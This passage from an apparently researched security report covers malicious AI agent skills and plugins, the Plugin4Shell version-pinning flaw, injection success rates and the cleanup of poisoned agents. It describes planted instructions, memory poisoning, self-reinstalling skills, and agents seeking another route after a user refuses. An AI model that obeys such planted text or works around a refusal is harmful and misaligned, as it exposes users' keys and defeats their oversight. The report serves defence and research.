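AIR had a reason to want a large number, because it was about to launch its own marketplace of vetted skills. By September it had raised $50 million and was selling a firewall that checks skills and plugins, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026). If AIR's count of agents is accurate, it means more than a download count would, because AIR counted the agents through the email addresses it received, so each of them had followed the new instructions and run the script.

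### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Criminals have also published harmless skills and made them malicious later. In August 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs reported a campaign on skills.sh, the catalogue run by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers published copies of existing skills under similar names. After many people had installed the copies, the attackers added instructions to collect server keys, cloud passwords and database credentials and send them out. Someone who read every file before the change would have had no reason to reject the skill.

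The "1.7 million downloads" in TechRadar's headline is the total number of installs for one family of related skills. TechRadar notes that this does not count unique users, so a person who installed three of the skills on two computers would add six. The total also doesn't show how many installs came before the malicious change, or how many of those users later updated.

Install counts can also be false, as tests on ClawHub and another marketplace have shown. The skills' install count suggests that they were prominent, but it can't be used to work out how many victims there were, and Zenity Labs could not provide a number.

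The company's own announcement, Zenity (2026), gives a smaller figure of more than 250,000 installs for a single skill. That skill was among the top 150 in a popular registry and went undetected for several months. Another malicious skill directed the agent to edit its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. A third uninstalled the tool Claude uses to create skills and took its place without notifying the user.

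Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs reported, but people who had already installed them have to delete their own copies.

Zenity announced these findings at the same time as AI Total, a free service that tests skills in a sandbox with decoys. Users would need to repeat such a test after each update, and from time to time for any skill that relies on an outside page.

### Plugin4Shell

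The usual defence against malicious updates is *pinning*, which means fixing an installed item to one reviewed version. Git, the program that records a repository's history, gives each saved version (a *commit*) a 40-character fingerprint. A plugin marketplace can store the fingerprint of the version it reviewed, and the agent should then install only that version.

On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* revealed that four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, for example by creating a branch (a named line of development) that Git used in place of the pinned commit. The agent would then install that code and report that it had installed the pinned version. Constantin (2026) writes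 in *Plugin4Shell* that one line of code fixes this by comparing the installed version with the pin and stopping if they differ.

An attacker could also use the flaw against people who had already installed the plugin, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. The attacker could release a harmless update, wait for the marketplace to pin it, and then set up the misleading branch. The next automatic update would bring in the malicious code.

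An attacker could probably reach far fewer people than the "millions of agents affected" in AIR's title suggests, because the attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim used. A dishonest plugin author would have that control, as would anyone who stole a maintainer's account or took over an abandoned project.

*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) adds that GitHub does not allow branch names that look like a commit hash, so the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot worked only with plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own server. Gemini CLI had a slightly different weakness, and AIR says that keeping plugins on GitHub does not protect Gemini CLI users.

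As of mid-September, nobody had reported a real attack. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fixed version | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The release notes mention a new check on plugin versions, and AIR confirmed that the fix works |
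| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub blocks the misleading branch names on its own site, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google has retired it for most users and directs them to its successor, Antigravity CLI |

OpenAI's release notes also show that the check was missing, so the evidence does not come only from a company with a product to sell. For Claude Code, AIR is the only public source for the number of the fixed version.

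Copilot users should install only plugins hosted on GitHub until a fix is confirmed. Gemini CLI users should switch to another agent. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off automatic plugin updates for any agent that doesn't fully verify what it installs. This prevents the attack that needs no click, but a manual update can still install the wrong code.

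### How to keep the approved version

The following steps apply to skills, plugins and prompts that a user has already checked and decided to keep.

1. Record what is approved. The record should give each item's source, exact version, reviewer and review date. A company that has never kept one should first find out what its staff have already installed. Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, in *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, list inventories and audits among the controls for skills. They also recommend checking a skill again before using it on another platform, where the same instructions may give it access to different tools.

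2. Keep a local copy, as with a bought prompt, and install from it. For a skill or plugin, this means the whole folder, including scripts and reference files. A company can put the copies in a repository of its own. The publisher can then no longer change what staff receive, and an attacker who takes over the original repository can't either.

3. Pin the version and verify it. If the item has to come from the publisher's repository, the pin should be the full fingerprint of a commit. A label such as "version 1.2" is weaker because the publisher can move it to different code. After installation, the user should compare the installed folder with the reviewed copy. It is worth repeating the comparison occasionally, because another item may have overwritten the files.

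4. Refuse items that take instructions from outside addresses. A useful test is to ask whether the agent would follow different steps if somebody rewrote the page tomorrow. A weather skill has to fetch a forecast, but it shouldn't fetch directions on what to install. (Fetched data can contain a planted instruction too, so the agent's access still matters.)

If the outside page is only documentation, the user can save a reviewed copy in the skill's folder and link to that instead. If the page explains how to install a program, the user can install it beforehand from its maker's website and remove the step from the skill. Doing this with AIR's skill would have led the user to Google's site. Scripts need the same attention, because a command to install the "latest" version of a package also brings in unreviewed code.

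5. Review the differences at each update. Comparing the new version with the approved one is usually much quicker than the first review. The user should reject an update that adds anything the item's purpose doesn't explain, and should find out the reason for any change of owner. The reviewer should read each new line together with the text around it, because an innocent-looking line may change the effect of an older one. If the publisher has rewritten most of the item, it needs a full review.

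These steps don't work for a custom GPT, because the user has no copy to keep or compare and the builder can change its instructions later. Users should give it only information they would be willing to share with any future version.

### When to accept an update

A user who pins a skill to its approved version and never updates it will keep any security flaws in its script. Pinning also doesn't protect against a malicious item that the first review missed, even after the store has deleted it.

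Plugin4Shell shows why a user should treat the agent differently from the items installed in it. Most people with automatic updates received the fixes for Claude Code and Codex before the public heard about the flaw. Sakis points out that people who had frozen an old version of either program needed to act. The release notes for the fixed version of Claude Code covered things like scrolling and loading speed, so someone who installed only updates described as security fixes would have skipped it.

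Updating immediately is also risky. The tampered releases of Amazon Q, Cline and the Claude Code extension, described in earlier sections, were each current for less than two days, so waiting three days before installing a new version would have avoided all three. A delay doesn't replace reading the changes, though, and it would not have helped with the skill that Zenity found, which went undetected for months. Waiting also becomes more dangerous once a company announces a security fix, because attackers then know where to look for the flaw.

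A reasonable policy depends on what the item contains:

| Item | When to update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or skill with only text | When the user needs something in the new version | It contains no code to patch, so an old version is usually safe to keep |
| Skill or plugin with scripts | After reviewing the changes, and promptly if they fix a security flaw | Both the old code and the new code can be dangerous |
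| Coding agent or editor | Within a few days for ordinary releases, and immediately for known security fixes | It has wide access, and few users can review its code themselves |

If the agent allows it, the user can turn off automatic updates for plugins but leave them on for the agent itself. The agent then stays patched, and the user can review plugin changes before installing them. The user then has to check for plugin updates regularly, for example once a month, and follow the publishers' security notices in between.

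A company that pins forty skills but has nobody to review their updates will end up with forty outdated copies. Turning automatic updates back on would save work, but it would let forty publishers change what the company's agents do. It is better to delete the skills that staff rarely use and keep only as many as somebody has time to review.

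## Limiting the damage and cleaning up after an infection

Anyone who uses enough prompts, skills and repositories from strangers will probably let in a malicious one, even with careful checks and pinned versions. The harm then depends on whether the model follows its instructions and what the agent can access. Models have become much better at refusing planted instructions, but the best results come from tests with text that an agent finds while working, such as webpages, rather than with items that the user installed.

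### How often current models follow planted instructions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. In July 2026, the testers ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The testers ran each agent both without restrictions and with an automated reviewer that blocks actions it classifies as too risky. Anthropic calls its version auto mode.

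| Agent and model | Attacks that worked, no restrictions | Attacks that worked, automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them against a newer one might do better. OpenAI updated its reviewer soon after the test and describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

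The share of attacks that succeed also depends on the task and the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safety document published with the model. No attack on a browser agent worked in 129 scenarios, but in a general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% worked within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's results for the older Opus 4.6, reproduced on the website SuperAlign, vary much more. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. No attacks worked in a coding test that allowed only terminal tools.

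Companies are hard to compare because they publish different things. In a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic had published injection results for four uses of its models and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for Gemini 3.

An agent may give more weight to a rule in its own instruction or memory files than to a sentence on a webpage. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested three such planted rules by giving agents ordinary tasks, with ten runs for each combination. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent followed the rule.

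| Model | Add code that exposes a private login key | Install an old package with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but it usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2 accepted the rule and only left the installation to the user, so its 0% for the package is not a sign of caution. All four models are older than those in the July test, and ten runs give only a rough rate. Even so, a model that resists obvious theft may still follow a harmful instruction that looks like routine work.

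### What each limit stops

Every limit on what an agent can do leaves a gap, so it makes sense to combine them.

| Limit | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Code that tries to reach the rest of the computer | The code can reach anything the user puts inside, and a wrong setting can open a way out |
| Narrow file access | Reading or changing files outside the task's folder | The item can still steal or damage files in that folder |
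| No standing credentials | Theft of keys that work for months | The item can misuse a temporary key until it expires |
| List of allowed network addresses | Sending data to the attacker's server, or downloading malware from it | An allowed site may accept uploads to the attacker's account |
| Human approval | A risky action that the person recognises | The person may approve it without reading or understanding it |

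VirusTotal recommends giving the agent a short-lived key for one task, when it needs it, instead of a standing credential, which is a password or key that stays on the machine between tasks. It also recommends blocking every network address by default and allowing only those the agent needs.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that the user has to configure each new capability. Users may be tempted to loosen the sandbox's restrictions a little each time something fails, until it no longer protects much.

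Researchers have tested many combinations of attack and defence only indirectly or not at all. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 in which someone had directly assessed whether the safeguard worked against it.

### One malicious skill in three set-ups

Suppose a developer installs a hypothetical skill called `release-notes`, which turns a project's history into a readable list of changes. It does this well, but its SKILL.md also contains an instruction for the agent to run a script, `prepare.py`, supposedly to tidy the history first. The script copies the cloud keys from the developer's home folder and sends them to the attacker's server. It then adds an instruction to the project's AGENTS.md for the agent to run the script at the start of every session.

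| Step | Full access | Approval prompts | Sandbox with a network list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the script | Works | Works if the developer approves | Works |
| The script reads the cloud keys | Works | Works | Fails, because the keys are outside the sandbox |
| The script contacts the attacker's server | Works | Works | Fails, because the address is not on the list |
| The script changes AGENTS.md | Works | Works | Works, unless the file is read-only |

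With full access, nothing interrupts the attack, and the developer sees only a good set of release notes.

If approval prompts are turned on, the agent asks before running `python3 prepare.py`. The developer can prevent the theft by refusing, but will get no further prompts after approving, because the approval covers everything the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem with an ordinary-looking set-up script, where the prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. Most products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A developer who refuses should also end the session and remove the skill because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal.

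In the sandbox, the script finds no keys and cannot reach the attacker, and the developer still gets the release notes. But AGENTS.md is part of the project, so the new line is still added to it. If the developer later opens the project outside the sandbox, the agent may run the script again, this time with access to the keys. The developer can prevent this by making instruction files read-only or by reviewing every changed file before copying the project out.

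The project's source code is also inside the sandbox. If the network list includes a site where anyone can open an account, the script could upload the code to the attacker's account there, as in the Claudy Day attack. The list should therefore contain as few such sites as possible.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In an experiment, the company hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

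Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. The environment is less likely to explain the decline over a session, since it stayed the same throughout.

An independent survey also suggests that many developers don't look closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared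 with 43% of the others. The sample wasn't representative, and people may describe their own habits inaccurately.

Many users turn permission prompts off altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. It also found that 43% of users of the command-line version had permanently allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A rule allowing Python would have let `prepare.py` run without asking the user for approval.

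People do pay attention to some approval requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. It therefore seems best to ask for approval only for a few actions with serious consequences, such as paying money, publishing files or changing the agent's instructions, and to show users exactly what will change.

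Automated review can handle routine requests, but it does not fully replace a sandbox. When the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, auto mode at first missed 12% of them, and still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic recommends manual review for important changes to live systems.

### What survives deletion

Deleting a malicious skill removes its folder, but several effects of the skill can remain, as VirusTotal's February 2026 examples from OpenClaw show.

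| What remains | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A running program | A prediction market tool opened a remote connection that could outlast the agent's task | Disconnecting the machine, then rebuilding it |
| A scheduled task | `wake-up` told the agent to process a file called HEARTBEAT.md every four hours, which let it receive new orders | Deleting the task and the file |
| A way to log in | `evilweather` showed the weather and tried to add the attacker's key to the machine's list of accepted login keys | Removing the key and rebuilding the machine |
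| Stolen keys | `rankaj` fetched weather data and sent out the file where users keep their keys | Cancelling the keys |
| Standing instructions | `devinism` added text to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads automatically | Restoring clean copies |

Not all of these were criminal. `devinism`'s author presented it as a harmless demonstration, and VirusTotal thought `wake-up` might be an art project. The login key would work only on a machine that accepts remote logins. But an attacker could use any of these methods.

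Poisoned instructions can also spread beyond the project where they started. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious npm package changed Claude Code's global memory and a setting that takes effect when the user submits a prompt. The changes affected every project and survived restarts. Anthropic blocked this route in version 2.1.50. If a poisoned AGENTS.md has reached a shared repository, deleting one copy doesn't remove the copies on colleagues' machines.

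Agents that save their own memories can also save false ones that look like ordinary preferences. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imported note that names the wrong recipient for reimbursements. The agent saves this as a rule and, after the note is gone, puts that recipient in an otherwise normal expense summary.

In tests of OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents that had saved a rule from outside content followed it in 59 to 76% of later sessions, depending on the agent and model. In a smaller experiment with Claude Code, the rate was still 50 to 60% after four unrelated sessions. These models are now old, but the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 also made the attacker's choice in 40% of later sessions after seeing a webpage image with planted instructions, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

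*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage separately with five other models. The agents saved the attacker's content in 77% of cases. A later session loaded it in 86% of those cases, and the agent acted on it in 65% of the sessions that loaded it. The whole attack worked 42% of the time. The success rate was 74% for false facts, 36% for changes to the agent's actions, and 7% for planted preferences.

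Gadgil and colleagues, by contrast, found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory files using outside content. Differences in method probably explain much of the difference in results. Wang and colleagues had the user ask the agent to adopt a working convention, which gave it a reason to save the rule, and Xie and colleagues used a different agent and different models. A malicious skill doesn't need the agent to edit its own memory if the skill's script can write to the memory file directly.

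A model that recognises a planted rule may still leave it in place. Opus 4.7 refused to recommend the credit card and warned the user, but in repeated sessions it left the rule in the file nine times out of ten. A weaker model that later opens the same project could follow it. In one case, GPT-5.2 copied the rule about the outdated package into AGENTS.md, where every new session would load it.

### Cleaning up, in order

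These steps are for an item that ran code or could reach keys or accounts. If someone pasted a poisoned prompt into a chatbot without tools or connected services, deleting the conversation and checking the saved memories is usually enough. The order of the steps matters because some can destroy evidence or expose new passwords if done out of order.

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it running. This cuts off remote control and stops further theft, whereas a shutdown would erase traces of running programs. If the machine is deleting files, switch it off immediately. If the agent runs on a company's server, pause it and disconnect its email, storage and other services.

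2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the item's folder, the agent's logs and memory files, and a list of running programs to an empty drive. Deleting the item first could remove the best record of what it read and where it sent the data, and the store may already have removed its own copy. Many people will have few logs to save, since only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues recorded or audited their agents' actions. This step should take minutes, because any stolen keys still work. A second person can start the next step at the same time.

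3. Cancel keys and passwords from a clean machine. Malware on the infected one could record the new passwords, as the Windows trojan in ClawHavoc could. Begin with the email account, because anyone who controls it can reset other passwords. Then replace every key the agent could reach, even without proof that it was stolen, and sign out of all open sessions. Nobody can cancel the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, so the owner has to move the money to a new one. Check each account for users, keys or email forwarding rules that the attacker may have added.

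4. Inspect memory and instruction files. Use a text editor, because an agent that opens the files may follow them. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* (2026) warns that planted instructions in MEMORY.md can survive indefinitely after the skill has gone. Other agents keep their memories elsewhere. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI adds them to GEMINI.md, Cline writes rules to `.clinerules`, and OpenCode saves whole sessions in a database. The search should cover scheduled tasks, accepted login keys and every project the agent has opened since the item arrived. Doing this before the rebuild prevents the user from copying a poisoned file onto the new system.

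5. Rebuild. If the item ran only in a sandbox, delete the sandbox and create a new one. If it ran code with normal access, erase the computer and reinstall everything, because an attacker with remote control could have changed anything. Restore documents from a backup made before the infection, and bring back only those instruction files that somebody has read. It is safest to start with an empty agent memory.

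6. Report the item to the store and to the site that hosts its files. Include the publisher, the exact version and the saved evidence. This comes last because it protects other people more than the victim, but colleagues who may have installed the same item need a warning straight after the first step. A company may also have to notify people whose data leaked, sometimes within days, so its lawyers should hear about the incident early.

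### How to tell that it worked

The easiest test is to try each old key from the clean machine and confirm that the service rejects it. This would have revealed the token Cline's maintainers missed. The account logs should also show no unfamiliar activity in the following weeks.

Defenders can record the agent's outgoing connections on the rebuilt machine and compare its instruction files with the clean copies after several sessions. A decoy key can also help, because any attempt to use it means that something is still reading the files or the attacker has regained access.

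One normal session after a clean-up is weak evidence that the infection is gone. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, some agents ignored a planted rule at first but followed it when tested after four unrelated sessions. In 56% of the later sessions in the main test, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the task and showed no sign of trouble. Somebody should therefore check the names, amounts and addresses in the agent's work against the original documents for the first few weeks. If a wrong detail or a deleted instruction comes back, they should disconnect the machine again and look for a file or key that the clean-up missed.

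## How stores and prompt libraries can screen what they list

A store's operator can stop a malicious item before anybody installs it, while a victim can only clean up their own computer afterwards. The operator can also see patterns that a single user can't, such as dozens of near-identical uploads from one account. ClawHub is the most useful example because it began 2026 with very little screening, added several layers during the year and described most of them in public.

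### ClawHub's screening since February 2026

ClawHub first relied on its users to report malicious skills. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, and any signed-in user could report one. The store automatically hid a skill after more than three people had reported it, and a moderator could then restore it, delete it or ban the publisher. To limit abuse, each user could have only 20 active reports. But the ClawHavoc attackers uploaded 386 skills in one day, and hiding them all through reports alone would have taken at least 78 users with 20 reports each.

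In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. If VirusTotal doesn't already have a result for the exact files, ClawHub uploads them, and a Gemini model reads the skill and summarises what it does. ClawHub automatically approves skills the model considers benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. In the announcement, OpenClaw called the system "not a silver bullet" and named Jamieson O'Reilly, who had faked a top ranking in the store a few weeks earlier, as lead security advisor.

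The store's own reviewer, ClawScan, started as an AI agent that looked for risks specific to agents. On 1 June, OpenClaw announced that NVIDIA's SkillSpector had become the third scanner whose results ClawScan uses to reach its verdict. SkillSpector could not block a skill by itself. In one case, it reported 173 findings, and ClawScan still rated the skill suspicious rather than malicious.

Each skill also received a Skill Card, which lists its publisher, its source and what it can do. ClawHub verifies these details itself instead of copying the publisher's description. In February, the scan began after the author had published the skill, but OpenClaw says that skills must pass the June checks before publication.

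By late November, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub labelled audited items Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and gave each item a separate risk level. The risk level describes how much damage an item could do with the access it needs, so an honest tool that publishes posts from the user's account may be rated medium. ClawHub had also added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. It can't yet inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them. Other stores could sensibly reject anything their scanners can't read. VirusTotal is no longer listed among the tools behind the public audit page, and it is unclear whether ClawHub still uses it.

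### Five skills that got through

Unit 42 tested the earlier screening by looking for harmful skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026. It found five that the store had not blocked.

| Skill | What it did | Result of screening |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistants for the trading site TradingView | Installed an infostealer on Macs | One passed, and the other had no verdict |
| `omnicogg` | Installed Atomic Stealer, the infostealer from ClawHavoc | VirusTotal rated it clean |
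| `money-radar` | Steered financial advice to the publisher's affiliate links | Not blocked |
| `letssendit` | Had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator | Not blocked |

Unit 42 divides these five skills into infostealers, a skill that escaped scanning, and skills built for financial gain. But `omnicogg` also carried an infostealer, so three of the five contained the kind of malware ClawHub had been trying to stop since February. The TradingView assistants, published on 17 May, used the same kind of fake "prerequisite" as more than 300 ClawHavoc skills.

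JFrog publicly described `omnicogg` in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. In this case, someone at the store could have read JFrog's report and removed the skill without a better scanner.

Agents that had installed the `letssendit` skill sent cryptocurrency to the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before giving them their share. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. The operator could then sell at the higher price and leave those buyers with the loss.

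OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42's review proves that harmful skills could get through, but readers can't calculate a failure rate because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined. Unit 42's parent company also sells protection against such skills. The review ended before ClawHub added NVIDIA's scanner, so it can't show whether the later screening works better.

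### Why `money-radar` is hard to classify

The `money-radar` skill offered to compare foreign banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server. Each product had an affiliate link, which normally earns the publisher a commission, and SKILL.md required the agent to use those links every time. The publisher could change the advice users received at any time by editing the list, without releasing a new version of the skill.

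This description involves no password theft or malware. Comparison websites earn commissions in a similar way, and some users may have received good recommendations. However, a user who asks an agent for advice expects it to consider the whole market, and here the publisher had already decided what it could recommend. The companies that used "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations in assistants' memories exploited the same trust.

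Disclosure would answer most of the objection. If the listing had said clearly that the skill covered only products that earned its author money, users could have made an informed choice about installing it. The server would still be a concern, because Unit 42 notes that its domain had already appeared in attacks that tamper with copied text.

Koc and colleagues compare such cases to "potentially unwanted applications", a category that Microsoft keeps separate from malware but still acts on. A store can likewise refuse to list a skill without proving that it is malware. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* rules, in force by July, ban deceptive financial workflows and tools that spend money without clear human approval. The first ban probably covers `money-radar`, and the second seems to cover `letssendit`.

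Rules like these require more judgement than a malware scan, so a store will make mistakes and honest authors need a way to appeal. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* describes how authors can request a new scan or explain why a flag is wrong. If ClawHub's pattern scanner wrongly rates one upload as malicious, the store may hide everything else by the same publisher until somebody reviews the case.

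### Verified publishers and signing

On npm, a package name can begin with a *scope*, such as `@company/`, and only accounts authorised by the scope's owner can publish under it. ClawHub uses the same format for plugins, but at first it did not guarantee that the publisher was authorised to use the scope. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at Manifold Security found 23 plugins under the `@openclaw` and `@clawhub` scopes that belonged to unrelated accounts. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub had not reserved its official scopes for every package already in the store. The researchers found no malicious code, but all 23 plugins could run code, and a careful user might well have chosen one because of its name.

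ClawHub unlisted the plugins and set up a procedure for claiming names, according to HEAL Security. OpenClaw's current rules require a package's scope to match the account that publishes it. If someone else has taken a name, its rightful owner can request it with public proof. Software can do nearly all of this kind of checking, so staff have to review only disputes.

Checking every publisher's identity would cost more and deter people who want to share a small tool without handing over documents. It would also reveal little about what a verified publisher uploads. A properly registered company could have published `money-radar`, and an attacker who steals a trusted account also gets its verified status.

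A digital signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular cryptographic key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Firefox normally installs only extensions that Mozilla has signed. If skills had been signed, an agent that checked the signatures could have rejected the kind of substituted code that Plugin4Shell allowed. In June, signing was still only a proposed step in ClawHub's process. Signing would not have stopped any of Unit 42's five skills, because their publishers could have signed them.

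### Delays, human review and updates

A store can hold new items for a few days before listing them. This would have slowed ClawHavoc, and several scanners could have begun detecting the attackers' files in the meantime. But a delay is only useful if someone or something examines the item while it waits, and it also holds up security fixes. A store could let urgent fixes through faster for publishers with a long record, but attackers would most want to steal those publishers' accounts.

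Human review is expensive at ClawHub's size. OpenClaw says it runs ClawScan on thousands of new versions a day. If there were 2,000 and each took a reviewer ten minutes, reviewing them would take about 333 hours of work a day.

| What people review | Versions a day | Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 42 |
| Those rated suspicious, at the 37.8% rate ClawHub recorded in May | 756 | 16 |
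| Those that contain code files, about 10% of skills in May | 200 | 4 |

Even the second row is probably too much for a free store. The third looks manageable, but it would miss skills that do harm through plain-language instructions, which made up most of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's October study. Four reviewers might do better to read items that are becoming popular, whatever they contain, since those can harm the most people.

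Reviewing updates matters as much as reviewing new items, as the cloned skills on skills.sh showed. ClawHub scans each new version, and reviewers could work much faster if they also saw what had changed since the previous one. Neither the scan nor the comparison would catch a change on an outside server, such as a new product list for `money-radar`. A store could refuse skills that fetch instructions from outside, or it could periodically recheck the addresses they use. Refusal is simpler, but it would exclude some legitimate skills whose authors want to keep the documentation up to date.

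### Declared permissions

ClawHub asks authors to state which passwords, keys and permissions a skill needs, and its scanners compare the statement with the skill's files. For example, *nvidia-nemoclaw*, a skill that installs OpenClaw in a sandbox, needed an NVIDIA key. The key made sense for the skill's purpose, but the listing mentioned no credentials. On the skill's store page, ClawHub rated it suspicious, with medium confidence.

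That warning may have gone to an author who forgot to fill in a field. It was still useful, because users deserve to know about the key before they install the skill. Authors can fix this sort of problem in minutes.

Declaring what access a skill needs does not limit what the skill can do. A phone's operating system can block an app from using the camera without permission, but a weather skill that declares only location access can still instruct the agent to read the user's email. The agent's developers would have to enforce the declaration, for example by running each skill in a sandbox with only the access it declared. Until they do, the store is only checking whether the declaration is honest, which helps more against careless authors than against those who lie.

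This choice is easier for prompt libraries, because they can require confirmation before a program loads a stranger's settings, as LangSmith now does.

### Removing items that people have installed

OpenClaw's rules allow ClawHub to hide or delete a listing, block downloads, cancel a publisher's access tokens and ban the account. These measures apply to the catalogue or the publisher, not to the copies on users' machines. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* advises users not to install a hidden or blocked release, but this advice comes too late for people who have already installed it.

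The number of such people can be large. Rotifer, a software project with its own skill scanner, reported that ClawHub had delisted its most downloaded skill after 311,000 downloads. Some of those downloads may have been repeats or fakes, and a delisted skill isn't necessarily malicious. Still, thousands of people may have kept using the skill after ClawHub delisted it.

Browser makers can block malicious extensions that users have already installed, as Mozilla does in Firefox. An agent store could do something similar if the agent regularly checked a list of withdrawn tool versions. But one wrong entry would disable a working tool for everybody at once, and anyone who gained control of the list could disable tools deliberately. A cautious design would automatically disable only confirmed malware and warn users about the other entries.

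Disabling a skill would not undo what it had already done, such as stealing keys or scheduling tasks, so the store also needs to tell users what happened and which keys to replace. OpenClaw's *Security* promises public disclosure when malicious content reaches users because of a failure in ClawHub itself, or when a flaw in the service means users have to protect themselves. It does not promise a notice to everyone who installed a skill that the store later removed. To send one, ClawHub would have to keep a record of who installed what, which some users would dislike.

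### What happened in older stores

Other stores have faced these problems for years, and the studies that Koc and colleagues cite mostly found failures. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, found that vetting was weak and that developers could change a skill's behaviour on their own servers after approval. In browser stores, many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones reviewers had already seen, and they stayed available after they were discovered. Malicious Python packages stayed available on mirrors (copies of the main registry) after researchers found them.

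These findings show what got through but not how much malware each measure kept out, so an operator can't use them to tell which measure works best. They do suggest two improvements that would take agent stores little effort. A store could compare each upload with everything it has previously removed, which should have caught the second fake "clawhub" skill on the day its author published it. It could also notify the sites that copy its catalogue of every removal.

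### Open or gated publishing

An open store lets an author publish a fix or a new tool the same day, without a company behind them. It also lets outsiders check what is listed. Koi Security, JFrog and Unit 42 could find malicious skills on ClawHub because anyone can download the files. ClawHub has since released its scan results, and OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) makes its scanning software available to other stores. Attackers can use that software to test their skills before uploading them, but they could already do much the same by publishing under a spare account.

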